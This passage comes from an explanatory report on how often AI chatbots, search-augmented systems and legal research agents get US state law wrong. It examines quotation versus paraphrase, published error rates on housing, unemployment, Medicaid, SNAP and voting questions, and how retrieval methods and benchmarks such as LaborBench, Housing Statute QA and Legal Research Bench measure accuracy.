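A shorter quotation would have been worse. In STARA's version of the Michigan rule, the date is in the middle of the sentence, so a system could replace the date with an ellipsis and the sentence would still read normally. Someone claiming benefits today would have no reason to doubt it.

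Exceptions are just as easy to cut off. Section 1375 of California's Unemployment Insurance Code makes a person who receives too much in benefits "liable for the amount overpaid unless" one of several conditions applies. One condition covers people who were not at fault, if it would be unfair to make them repay. A quotation that ended before "unless" would be exact, but it would lead these people to believe that they owe the money.

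Sometimes the exception to a rule is in a separate paragraph, and an important term has its own definition. Section 8-73-110(3) of the Colorado statutes reduces unemployment benefits for people who also receive certain retirement payments. The next subparagraph exempts a lump sum if the person meets all the conditions, including putting the money into a retirement account for at least a year and proving this by a deadline.

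The reduction also applies only to plans that a "base period employer" contributed to. The base period is typically the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, so a pension from a job that ended ten years ago would not normally reduce benefits. A claimant who read only the sentence about reducing benefits would miss both points.

In Worledge and colleagues' test, only three of 1,383 citations in quoted answers failed to support any claim in their sentence, all because the system had quoted the source out of context. In one case, the system was asked about property rights under India's constitution and quoted an option from a multiple-choice quiz as if the website had stated it as fact.

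That rate may be too optimistic for statutes. The systems quoted from passages of about 1,000 characters, but an exception or definition in a state code can be many pages away. The raters looked for support in the cited source, but a different section could still change the result.

A system told to copy a text may not copy it exactly. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) reports that language models told to extract the established facts from criminal court opinions occasionally invented text, particularly around special characters and uncommon legal terms. Software can catch many of these errors by matching the quotation against the source, but an exact quotation of an expired rule will also pass this check.

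### Quotations joined by generated text

Some systems combine quotation with their own wording. In *SEMQA*, Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) had models copy the factual parts of an answer from several sources, mark the source of each part, and write only the connecting words. To train and test the models, they collected 4,009 human-written answers of this kind to 1,376 questions, with Wikipedia as the source.

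The researchers then compared two sets of answers from Google's PaLM 2, a model from 2023. One set used marked quotations, and the other restated the sources and added citations. Raters found the quoted answers more correct and their sources more helpful, though the answers were slightly less fluent. Raters also evaluated the quoted answers more than twice as fast per word, but these answers were generally longer, so the time saved on a whole answer was smaller than that figure suggests. Answers written by people in the same format got almost perfect fluency scores, so the format doesn't have to make answers awkward to read.

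This design depends on the quotations containing the facts and the connecting words adding little. But in a statute, connecting words such as "and", "or", "if" and "unless" often decide the result. Colorado's exemption for lump sums, for example, requires a person to meet all the listed conditions. A system that quoted every condition exactly but joined them with "or" would describe a far more generous rule. The connecting text can also contain facts of its own. In one of the researchers' examples, PaLM 2 put the dates of several productions of *Beauty and the Beast* there, where a reader gets no help in checking them.

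*A Tree-of-Thoughts Inspired Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Judgement Summarization using LLMs* (2026) compared three kinds of summaries of court judgments, using DeepSeek and Llama models. Summaries that combined extracted passages with restatement were better overall than those that used either method alone, but they weren't necessarily more faithful to the judgments.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote from memory. For each question, a model wrote several answers, and software measured how much of each one appeared word for word in Wikipedia. The researchers then trained the model to favor answers with more matching text. For one small Llama 2 model, the average share of matching text rose from 35% to 55% in answers to questions, and from 26% to 59% in a separate task, continuing a passage of text.

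The training also made the Llama model more truthful on a standard test of common misconceptions. Its share of truthful answers rose from 54% to 62%, while its share of informative answers fell from 92% to 89.5%.

The measure of quoting is too loose for legal work. It counts matches of 25 characters, the length of "each being in a different", a fragment of the federal employer definition that gives neither the number of days nor the unit of time. The score also doesn't distinguish many short fragments from a few long passages. A model that quotes from memory may reproduce an old version of a statute. The researchers stress that the collection used to check quotations must be reliable, which for state law would mean keeping it current.

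### Why many readers still need a restatement

Quoting the law is safest when the reader can understand it. *AugAbEx* (2025), citing a 2023 study, says that paraphrasing errors and misused legal terms make abstractive summaries of court cases unreliable for legal professionals. But an exact quotation won't help a tenant or an unemployed worker much if they misread it, and they may not know what a term like "base period employer" means.

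Evidence from other fields supports plainer wording. In *Comparative Evaluation of Text and Audio Simplification* (2025), people who listened to simplified health information generally understood it better than those who heard the original. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from scientific and technical fields preferred a model's simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. The second result is weaker evidence because it measures preference rather than understanding. Neither study tested whether people could apply a legal rule to their own situation.

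Some questions also can't be answered with a quotation. No state's code contains a sentence explaining that its definition of "employer" matches the federal one, so someone has to compare the two texts and draw the conclusion. Similarly, when a deadline is in one subsection and its exception is in another, someone has to combine them.

Worledge and colleagues found this problem in their Wikipedia puzzles. When asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted system gave four accurate quotations about the films and directors but did not answer the question. The entailed system answered "no" and named the two nationalities. About half of the quoted puzzle answers that raters marked down also gave the facts without the conclusion.

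The researchers recommend quoted or extractive answers for lawyers searching legal documents, and paraphrased or entailed answers for members of the public who need those documents in simpler language. They add that an expert should still check the simplified versions, but few people who ask a chatbot about their rent will be able to arrange this.

They also suggest mixing the methods within one answer, as journalists do, by quoting the parts that most need checking and restating the rest. For the Colorado question, the system would state in plain words that the state and federal tests are the same, then print the two clauses side by side.

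## How often do general chatbots get state law wrong?

General chatbots still make mistakes about state law, but there is no single error rate. Published figures range from no factual errors on routine questions about voting in three states to about three wrong answers in four on one Medicaid income limit. Much of this range comes from differences in subject, whether the chatbot searched the web, and whether the testers counted an incomplete answer as an error.

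### Answers from memory in 2024

Lawyers working with Curran and colleagues compared 900 summaries of the law with the provisions that three late-2024 models had cited from memory. Overall, 45% of the models' replies for Los Angeles contained a hallucination, compared with 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The rates for major errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance.

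Only the Los Angeles replies concern a US state. The rates also don't show how often the advice was wrong, because the lawyers graded the summaries rather than the answers.

The error rate also varied by area of law:

| Area of law | Los Angeles | London | Sydney | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% | 65% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% | 55% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% | 51% |
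| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% | 44% |

Housing had the highest rate in every city. Each figure for a single city is based on 75 replies, so differences of a few points mean little.

In the paper's breakdown by area of law, the columns for minor and major errors appear to be swapped. For Los Angeles, the "minor" column adds up to 72 and the "major" column to 64, but the main results give 64 minor errors and 72 major ones. The totals for London and Sydney are reversed in the same way. This doesn't affect the combined rates in the table above, but a reader who took the columns at face value would think Los Angeles had 23 major errors on crime and traffic, when it had eight.

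Only 0.5% of the models' replies named a law that didn't exist. In the other errors, the law was real but the model either cited a section that wasn't in it or described the section wrongly, so a user who only checked that the law existed would have found nothing wrong. For example, one question was about what happens to a criminal case in Sydney if the defendant runs away. The model replied that the court could issue an arrest warrant, and cited section 176(1) of a real statute on the administration of sentences. That section lets offenders go to court if the parole authority relied on false information about them.

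All three models cited the same law about 40% of the time, but their answers matched on the exact provision only 8% of the time, so asking a second chatbot would often not have resolved the question either.

### Why a model may know one place's law better

Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn a law less well when less has been written about it. They cite earlier research in which models made more errors about things that appeared rarely in their training text. California has 39 million people and New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, has 8 million, so law firms and bloggers have probably written far more about California's laws.

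The Sydney results offer some support. Errors appeared in 39% of the models' replies that cited the Fair Work Act, an employment law that covers all of Australia, and in all 32 replies that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which covers only New South Wales.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers had no access to the training data and did not try to establish a cause. The two Australian laws also differ in subject, and housing was the hardest area in Los Angeles and London too. Population doesn't explain London's result. Much of the law that applies there covers all of England and Wales, which have around 60 million people, but the models did worse on it than on California's law.

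How a place organizes its laws may also matter. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London. Four California codes made up 57% of the Los Angeles citations. It may be easier for a model to name the right law when a single Family Code covers most family disputes.

If the explanation is right, people in Vermont or Wyoming should get worse answers than Californians, but Curran and colleagues tested only one US state. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) covered all fifty states and the District of Columbia. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three income limits in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Both models answered each question twice from memory, with their reasoning set to the minimum.

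The chatbots gave the right income limit for pregnant women and for infants in 48% to 68% of replies, but the right limit for parents in only 21% to 28%. Some of the wrong answers were another state's current limit. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol answered a question about infants in New Mexico with New York's limit, 405% of the federal poverty level. It gave another state's limit both times on 25 of the 153 questions, and Claude did so on 10.

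Feng found no significant tendency for models to repeat a limit they had right for one state when answering about others. The test could easily have missed such a tendency, though, because only 35 states had a limit that no other state shared.

### How a training date makes the law stale

A model's training text ends at a date called its cutoff. If a legislature changes a rule after that date, a model answering from memory will still have the old version. A change made shortly before the cutoff can also cause errors, because the training text may contain years of articles about the old rule and only a few about the new one.

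Outdated limits were the most common repeated error in answers to Feng's question about parents. Claude gave an outdated limit both times for 12 of the 51 jurisdictions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 13. These limits go out of date quickly. Some states set them in dollars, so the equivalent percentage of the poverty level changes every year.

An outdated answer can easily look like another state's law. Claude put Oklahoma's limit for parents at 41%, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Claude gave 37 repeated wrong answers that matched another state's limit. Feng counted only 10 of them, after excluding those that also matched a past limit of the state asked about, or its current limit stated with or without a standard five-point allowance.

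*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) measured the effect of the cutoff directly, using German federal law. One of its questions concerns a tenant who receives an eviction notice in February 2025 and objects by email on grounds of hardship. Such objections needed a handwritten signature until January 1, 2025, when email became sufficient. A model that applies the old rule will wrongly answer that the objection is invalid.

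The researchers put 115 such questions to two models whose training ended before the changes. A language model graded the answers, and its grades closely matched a legal expert's on a sample.

| Right outcome | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% |

Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have got about half of those right. None of the answers from memory had fully correct reasoning. The researchers told the models to decline if they lacked the information. Claude declined 22 times, but ChatGPT-5.1 never did. When the researchers supplied the version of the statutes in force on the relevant date, both models got at least 83% of the outcomes right.

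Web search can also lead models to apply current law when an older version governs. Courts often decide a dispute under the law in force when the events took place, but search engines tend to return the current text. In a separate set of questions that depended on older versions of the law, models with web search scored 20 to 24 percentage points lower on events before late 2014 than on more recent ones.

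These rates come from another country and from models that have since been replaced, so they can't be applied to US states. But state legislatures change their laws every year, and any model that answers from memory has no information about changes made after its training cutoff.

### Voting rules in ten states, with web search

Newer chatbots usually search the web when answering questions about state law. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six of them for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a group that studies disinformation and extremism. In June 2026 they collected 2,400 replies about elections in ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search available. Of these, 600 came from tests of how the chatbots handled misleading claims. The other 1,800 answered ordinary questions about voting, such as how to register or what identification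 to bring.

In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were right on the main point but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. The remaining 12% or so were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. Most of the gap between the languages came from omissions.

The models' results varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and 82% of the Spanish ones, while Meta's Muse Spark did so for 61% and 38%.

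Several of the most common errors involved laws that had recently changed:

- **Arizona:** Voters can confirm their identity if the signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file. Five of the six models gave them five business days after the election to do so. A temporary law for the 2024 to 2026 elections allows five calendar days. For the election on November 3, 2026, this moved the last day from Tuesday, November 10 to Sunday, November 8.
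- **Minnesota:** Models often stated that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a notary or a registered Minnesota voter. Since a change in 2024, any adult US citizen can be a witness.
- **Pennsylvania:** In at least one of the two languages, every model stated that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could by itself invalidate a mail ballot. A court had ruled in 2025 that it could not.

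Searching the web didn't prevent these errors, probably because pages describing the old rules were still online. But not searching seems to have been worse. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources, which the model probably wrote without searching, were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

The wording of a question mattered too. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on their mail ballots, but officials can check the signature instead if the number is missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail, as a voter who had never heard of the rule would have to, nine of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only four of those explained what happens without it.

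Accuracy also differed by state. For Ohio, 28% of answers were outdated or wrong, compared with 7% for Georgia, which has a similar population. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that the states with the lowest accuracy (Ohio, Arizona and North Carolina) all have layered rules with recent changes. This pattern fits the results better than state size does, but it doesn't rule out the theory about training text, since these models could look things up.

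The overall rates are probably higher than a national test would find, because the researchers chose states partly for their recent rule changes and legal disputes. They also asked each question only once and tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the apps that voters use.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports more favorable results. The group, which works on election issues, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search common questions about voting. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's replies and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none of 402 replies contained one.

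Some of that improvement may not be real. During the second round, Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, and at least 79 of the 402 replies were such lists, which contain no statements that could be wrong. The second round also covered only three states, down from six.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. De la Fuente and colleagues covered the same three states but asked about more obscure rules and marked answers down for leaving things out. States United counted only false statements as errors and reported omissions separately. It found, for example, that ChatGPT left out at least one candidate in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor.

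*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an NPR story, describes a third test, which consultants ran on seven AI products in October, just before the midterm elections. They found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

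### Food benefits, and what the chatbot doesn't ask

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people on low incomes buy food. The federal government pays for it, but the states run it, and their income limits and deadlines vary. *Public Benefits Bench*, from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tests models on questions from SNAP applicants and recipients across all fifty states. Vals AI published results for the first group of models in June 2026. It tested each model with and without web search, and with and without the chance to ask the user follow-up questions.

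| Average score, June 2026 | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation with follow-up questions | 52.7% | 58.4% |

The score is the share of an expert's criteria that the answers met, with about seven criteria per question. An answer can lose points for omitting a useful warning as well as for making an error, so a score of 28% doesn't mean that 72% of the answers were false. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts on about 81% of a sample of criteria.

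Conversation helped much more than web search did. Whether a family qualifies can depend on its income, who lives in the household and what it spends, and a model that gets only one short question has to guess or give a general answer. But the test may exaggerate the benefit, because another model played the user and asked follow-up questions, which gave the chatbot more chances to cover the points on the expert's list.

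In one published conversation, a user in Missouri asks how long unused benefits stay on the card after a case closes. Missouri removes each deposit 274 days after issuing it, even if the person is still using the card. The model found that federal rules let states choose between this method and one that counts from the last time the card was used, but it couldn't find a public page showing which one Missouri uses. It handled this well by telling the user so and advising them to spend each deposit within about nine months, which is safe under either method.

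Scores have risen since June, when the best model reached 68.1% with both web search and conversation. By October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%. But newer models didn't always do better. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%, about ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, studied 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 and found that newer models gave more advice on users' specific legal situations and referred them to lawyers less often. Four attorneys reviewed 40 of the study's conversations, and one of their main complaints was that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts.

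The state can be one of those facts. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 whether a worker who shouted "I resign" during an argument had really resigned. They didn't mention a state, and the reply began with the assumption that the worker was in California. Although this assumption was explicit, a worker in another state might overlook it and rely on the wrong law.

State law can also matter when the user doesn't ask about it. In October 2026, Prem and Kshirsagar found that all the leading chatbots gave users direct links to election betting markets (*Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, 2026). Section 47.02 of the Texas Penal Code makes it a misdemeanor to bet on the result of an election.

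### Why a high LegalBench score says little about state law

Models do much better on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. On October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* rankings with a score of 88.56%. That score does not measure how often the model gets state law right.

LegalBench covers six kinds of task: spotting legal issues, recalling rules, predicting outcomes, applying rules, interpreting legal text and recognizing what a legal argument is meant to do. Most of these test legal reasoning more than knowledge of state law. For example, a model can interpret a contract clause it is given without knowing any state's rule on security deposits.

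Even the recall tasks reveal little about a particular state. In *rule_qa*, Guha describes one that asks models to state legal rules or identify where they appear in the law. Its 50 questions cover both federal and state law. Even if all of them were about state law, they would average only one per state. The example that Vals AI prints from this task concerns federal court procedure rules.

The version of GPT-4o that Curran and colleagues tested scores 82% on LegalBench, yet 43% of its replies about Los Angeles contained a hallucination. LegalBench may still help with ranking models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores lower, at 69%, and 71% of its replies that named a law contained errors, compared with 54% of GPT-4o's. But a tenant in Los Angeles could not have used either model's LegalBench score to estimate how often the model would make a mistake.

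## How much does it help to search the state code before answering?

Searching the law first makes a model's answers more accurate, but most of the errors remain. In tests on unemployment insurance, eviction law and general US legal research, search removed between about a quarter and just under half of the errors on average. The remaining errors occurred either because the search missed the right text or because the model had the text and still answered wrongly.

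### How a search-first system works

Hariri and Ho built a typical system of this kind around StateCodes, their 2023 collection of state law. To keep the task manageable, they used only the statutes and regulations on unemployment insurance. The system handles a question in six steps:

1. Software cuts each section into pieces of up to 1,000 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. Neighboring pieces overlap by 200 tokens, so a 2,600-token section becomes three pieces that cover tokens 1 to 1,000, 801 to 1,800 and 1,601 to 2,600. No piece crosses from one section into the next.
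2. A search program scores the pieces against the question.
3. The program keeps the five pieces with the highest scores.
4. It replaces each piece with the full section that the piece came from. If two pieces come from the same section, that section appears only once.
5. The language model receives the title, web address and full text of these sections along with the question, and writes an answer with its reasoning.
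6. A second prompt tells the model to convert its answer to "true" or "false" in a fixed format.

One question was whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from federal unemployment tax law. The search returned Section 23.20.520 of the Alaska Statutes, which contains definitions. The model answered that Alaska's definition differs, then converted this to "true".

Restoring the full section helps when an exception comes a few paragraphs after the sentence that matched the question, but not when the exception is in another section, unless that section is also in the top five. The collection also had no federal law, so a model comparing Alaska's rule with the federal one had to take the federal rule from the background text in the question or from memory. That may be why Gemini misstated the federal threshold in the Colorado example.

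### Keyword search and embedding search

Keyword search is one of two common ways to score a piece of text against a question. It looks for words that appear in both. In BM25, a widely used version, a rare word counts for more than a common one, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. If a question contains the word "lockout", a section that also contains it will score highly, because the word appears in few sections.

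Embedding search tries to compare meanings. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. To score a section, the program multiplies each number in the question's list by the matching number in the section's list and adds up the results. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but an invented example with two shows the idea. Suppose a tenant asks how to get her deposit back:

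| Text | Embedding | Score against the question |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's question | (0.9, 0.1) | |
| Section on returning a tenant's "security" | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 |
| Section on parking | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

The section on returning a "security" ranks first even though it never uses the word "deposit". Keyword search might have missed it.

Embedding search works better with ordinary sentences than with the strings of keywords many lawyers learned to use. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), embedding search was enough for most of the queries, but keyword queries had the highest rate of unhelpful results, at 38%.

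The choice of search method made little difference in Hariri and Ho's test. Average F1 was 0.65 with BM25 and between 0.66 and 0.68 with the three embedding models. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compared eight systems on civil-law texts and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The most reliable system combined BM25 with GPT-5, while systems built on a small Llama 3 model hallucinated in up to nearly half of their responses. An old search method like BM25 can apparently work well if the model using the results is good enough.

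### How the Labor Department's tables became questions

Hariri and Ho built the LaborBench questions from the 2023 edition of the Labor Department's comparison. That edition has 86 tables in eight chapters, and most tables have a row for each state, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

The researchers turned each column heading into a question with a blank for the state's name. For instance, a column on state taxes became a question about whether claimants can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits. The text just before the table usually became the question's background. This produced about 3,700 questions, whose answers may be a number, text, or yes or no.

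The main test used only yes-or-no questions. Hariri and Ho created 1,272 additional ones by converting 20 tables, mostly by asking whether a state had an explicit provision on some point. These are a few rows from the table on the definition of "employer":

| State | Entry in the department's table | Does the state's definition differ from the federal one? |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Not listed | No |
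| Alaska | Any time | Yes |
| Arkansas | 1 employee | Yes |
| California | Over $100 | Yes |

Alabama gets a "no" only because the department left it out of the table. If the department's lawyers overlook a state's provision, the answer key will have a false "no", and a model that finds the provision will be marked wrong. Afane and colleagues later found that this had happened many times.

The department also hadn't published the citations behind its tables, so researchers had to check by hand whether the system had found the right section of the state code. They could use LaborBench only to check whether an answer matched the answer key.

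### What search changed for models of 2024

Hariri and Ho tested five models with search, and three of them from memory as well. Each cell in the table gives the score from memory first, then the score with search.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.45 → 0.57 | 0.52 → 0.81 | 0.48 → 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.53 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.56 | 0.67 → 0.86 | 0.55 → 0.67 |
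| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 → 0.63 | 0.45 → 0.54 | 0.76 → 0.88 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.56 → 0.70 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 0.11 → 0.64 | 0.18 → 0.64 |

The average gain in F1, 0.18, is larger than most users of these models would have seen. F1 rose by 0.13 for DeepSeek and 0.11 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini lowered the average from memory because it answered "no" to nearly everything and so found only 11% of the true "yes" cases. The average with search also includes Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, which have no scores from memory. Accuracy rose more evenly, by 12 or 13 percentage points for each of the three models tested both ways.

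These scores imply that about 42% of the answers in the key were "yes". A system that always answered "no" would have been right 58% of the time, more often than any of the three models answering from memory. A system that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 of about 0.59. Afane and colleagues give 0.67, perhaps because they calculated it after adding provisions that were missing from the original key.

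Search mainly helped the models find provisions they would otherwise have missed, and did much less to stop false "yes" answers. With search, GPT-4o mini answered "yes" to roughly seven questions in ten, when the right answer was "yes" for about four in ten. One likely reason is that a search nearly always returns something on the right subject, and a model can easily mistake a related provision for the one in the question. Hariri and Ho conclude that the models remained poor at judging whether a retrieved section supported a "yes".

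Asking the models to reason step by step and cite the most relevant of the retrieved sections barely changed average accuracy, which rose from 0.66 to 0.67. The models chose the top search result almost half the time, and almost a fifth of the time they found none of the results relevant. When they found none relevant, they identified only 12% of the true "yes" cases. The prompt included an instruction to treat a lack of relevant citations as a sign that the answer was "no", which encouraged this. A user who sees only the final "no" can't tell whether the state has no such rule or the search failed to find it.

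### Why search helped some states more than others

Search raised average F1 by only 0.05 for California but by 0.30 for Idaho. Average F1 ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi without search, and from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas with it.

Less populous states tended to gain more from search. The correlation between a state's population and its gain was −0.40, so population accounts for about 16% of the variation between states. Texas doesn't fit the pattern, and without it the correlation strengthens to −0.58. Hariri and Ho also checked 2,970 other measures of state politics and institutions, but none predicted the gain after they corrected for the number of tests.

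The link with population fits the idea that models learn more about large states during training, which would leave less for a search to add. But Mississippi and Louisiana, which had the highest and lowest scores from memory, are neighbors, and neither is especially large. Each state also has only a few dozen questions, so a handful of unusual ones could raise or lower its score a lot.

### Questions that share few words with the statute

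LaborBench made the search fairly easy because the researchers had already removed every law that wasn't about unemployment insurance. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder task, Housing Statute QA. It has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about eviction law, and the search covers all of a state's available statutes, which range from about 11,000 to 156,000 passages depending on the state.

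The questions come from a database that legally trained researchers and students compiled for the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid. They looked up each state's law by hand and recorded the statutes that supported their answers. Zheng and colleagues matched these citations to the state codes of 2021, or the latest edition available, so software could check whether a search had found a supporting statute.

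Many of the questions share few words with the law that answers them. One question about Alabama is "Does the law specify rebuttals available to tenants subject to eviction proceedings?" The answer is yes, but the supporting sections use terms such as "defense", "counterclaim" and "waiver". Under one of them, a landlord who knowingly accepts rent after a tenant has broken the lease generally loses the right to end the lease over that breach. A program searching for the word "rebuttals" would miss this section, although a lawyer would recognize it as something a tenant could argue in court.

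The questions and their supporting statutes average 0.09 on a standard 0-to-1 scale of shared wording, compared with 0.27 for Natural Questions, a popular test of general search. The next table shows how often each method found the supporting statutes among its first ten results.

| Search method | At least one supporting statute | All supporting statutes |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 41% | 18% |
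| E5-large (embeddings) | 51% | 24% |
| E5-Mistral (embeddings, larger model) | 65% | 36% |

The true success rate lies between the two columns. Finding one statute may not be enough to answer a question, but the list of supporting statutes can also include irrelevant ones, because Zheng and colleagues split many of the original questions into several yes-or-no questions and kept the full list of citations for each. All the methods did about equally well when a question and its statute shared many words. The larger embedding model did better than the others when they shared few.

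Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write a guess at the legal rule that applied, and added this text to the search. BM25's success rate for finding at least one statute rose from 41% to 51%, and E5-Mistral's from 65% to 69%. The guessed rule can help even if it's wrong, as long as it contains the kind of language that statutes use, such as "defense" instead of "rebuttal". But when GPT-3.5 wrote a full step-by-step answer instead of a rule, E5-large's success rate fell from 51% to 44%.

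### Search errors and reading errors

A better search can prevent errors that happen because the search missed the right section, but not errors the model makes when it has the right section. An overall accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Hariri and Ho's hand check of 30 outputs, mentioned earlier, separates search failures from the model's errors. The right section was among the top five results in 28 outputs (93%), and the model cited it in 22 (73%). The researchers report 79% accuracy for answers with the right citation, but no whole number out of 22 gives 79%. They seem to have swapped that figure with the 77% they report for a different rate, since 17 out of 22 is 77%. If so, the search missed the right section twice, the model failed to cite it six times when the search had found it, and the model cited it but gave the wrong answer five times. That means 11 of the 13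 failures came after the search had found the right section.

Zheng and colleagues studied the same question by giving two small models different texts to work from and comparing the accuracy of their answers.

| Text supplied with the question | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 59% |
| A rule guessed by GPT-3.5, with no statute | 69% | 70% |
| A passage found by the best search | 72% | 69% |
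| The supporting statutes | 78% | 75% |

GPT-4o mini got 28% of the questions wrong with search and 22% wrong when given the supporting statutes, so a perfect search would have removed only about a fifth of its errors. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test, such as a wrong answer key or a relevant statute missing from the collection.

A guessed rule helped the models nearly as much as a search did, and it helped Llama slightly more. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to fall back on typical eviction law if it didn't know the state's rule, and states' laws are probably similar enough for this to work much of the time. The search put a supporting statute first for only 30% of the questions, yet Llama was right 69% of the time when it used just the top result. Much of the improvement in this test therefore came from having any relevant text to reason about. That wouldn't help a tenant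 in a state with an unusual rule, and could even mislead them.

Better search tools also change which errors remain. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) sorts errors into search failures, reasoning failures and hallucinations. Kanon 2 Embedder, a specialized embedding model, led to far fewer search failures, so a larger share of the remaining errors came from the language model, and the choice of language model mattered more. In that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro hallucinated in 5.7% of cases on average and GPT-5.2 in 11.3%.

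### Agents that search more than once

A system that searches only once has to answer from whatever that search returns. Many systems in 2026 are agents, which choose their own searches, read the results and decide whether to search again. An agent that finds a reference to another section can open that section.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. Practicing attorneys wrote 413 research questions on US federal and state law, each with a reference answer and a list of points that any correct answer must contain. The models had up to three hours per question and could search the web and a database of court decisions, open pages and consult documents they had saved.

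An answer counts as correct only if it covers every point on the list, about nine on average, and its cited links are valid and lead to the authorities it claims. An answer with a 90% chance of covering each of nine points would cover all nine only about 39% of the time, assuming the chances were independent. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and on a sample its decisions matched the majority view of three attorneys 87% of the time.

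The table shows four of the 13 models. "No tools" means that the model answered from memory in a single reply.

| Model | Fully correct, no tools | Fully correct, with tools | Tool uses per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 29 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 67 | $7.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.5% | 20.8% | 22 | $0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9% | 15.5% | 112 | $1.74 |

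Every model did better with tools than the best model did without them. Part of this gap arises because answers had to cite valid sources, which is hard to do from memory. With partial credit, the gap is narrower but still large. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 63% of the available points without tools and 85% with them.

More searching didn't make a model more reliable. Kimi K2.6 used its tools nearly four times as often as Claude Opus 4.8 and was fully correct about a third as often. Drozdov and colleagues found that the stronger agents spent more of their effort reading and checking the sources they found, while weaker ones kept running new searches.

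Newer models have since done better. In the November 5, 2026 update of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, or 116 of the 208 test questions. Three other models were one question behind. More expensive searches were not always better. Two of those three models got the same score, but Muse Spark 1.3 Max spent an average of $0.59 and about five minutes on each question, while Claude Fable 5.1 spent $23.06 and nearly an hour.

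An agent also has to recognize when it needs to search. *LRAS* (2026) examined 705 legal questions that a model had got wrong. When the model could search, it did so for only 202 of them, and the search led to a correct answer for 58. A system that always searches the state code first, like Hariri and Ho's, avoids missed searches but can still answer incorrectly after searching.

Agents had particular trouble with questions that required them to combine or reconcile several authorities, such as the laws of different states or conflicting court decisions. Drozdov and colleagues report that the models were fully correct on 20% of these questions and 30% of the others, and that every model did worse on questions of this kind. The models did about as well as usual on questions about whether a rule was still good law.

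The results also varied by subject. Family law, which is mostly state law, had the lowest average, with 15% of answers fully correct, compared with 44% for health law. The results don't include a separate score for questions about state codes. By November, the best model on family law, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 10 of the 22 family law questions in the test set (45%) fully correct.

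## How reliable are commercial legal research tools and fifty-state surveys?

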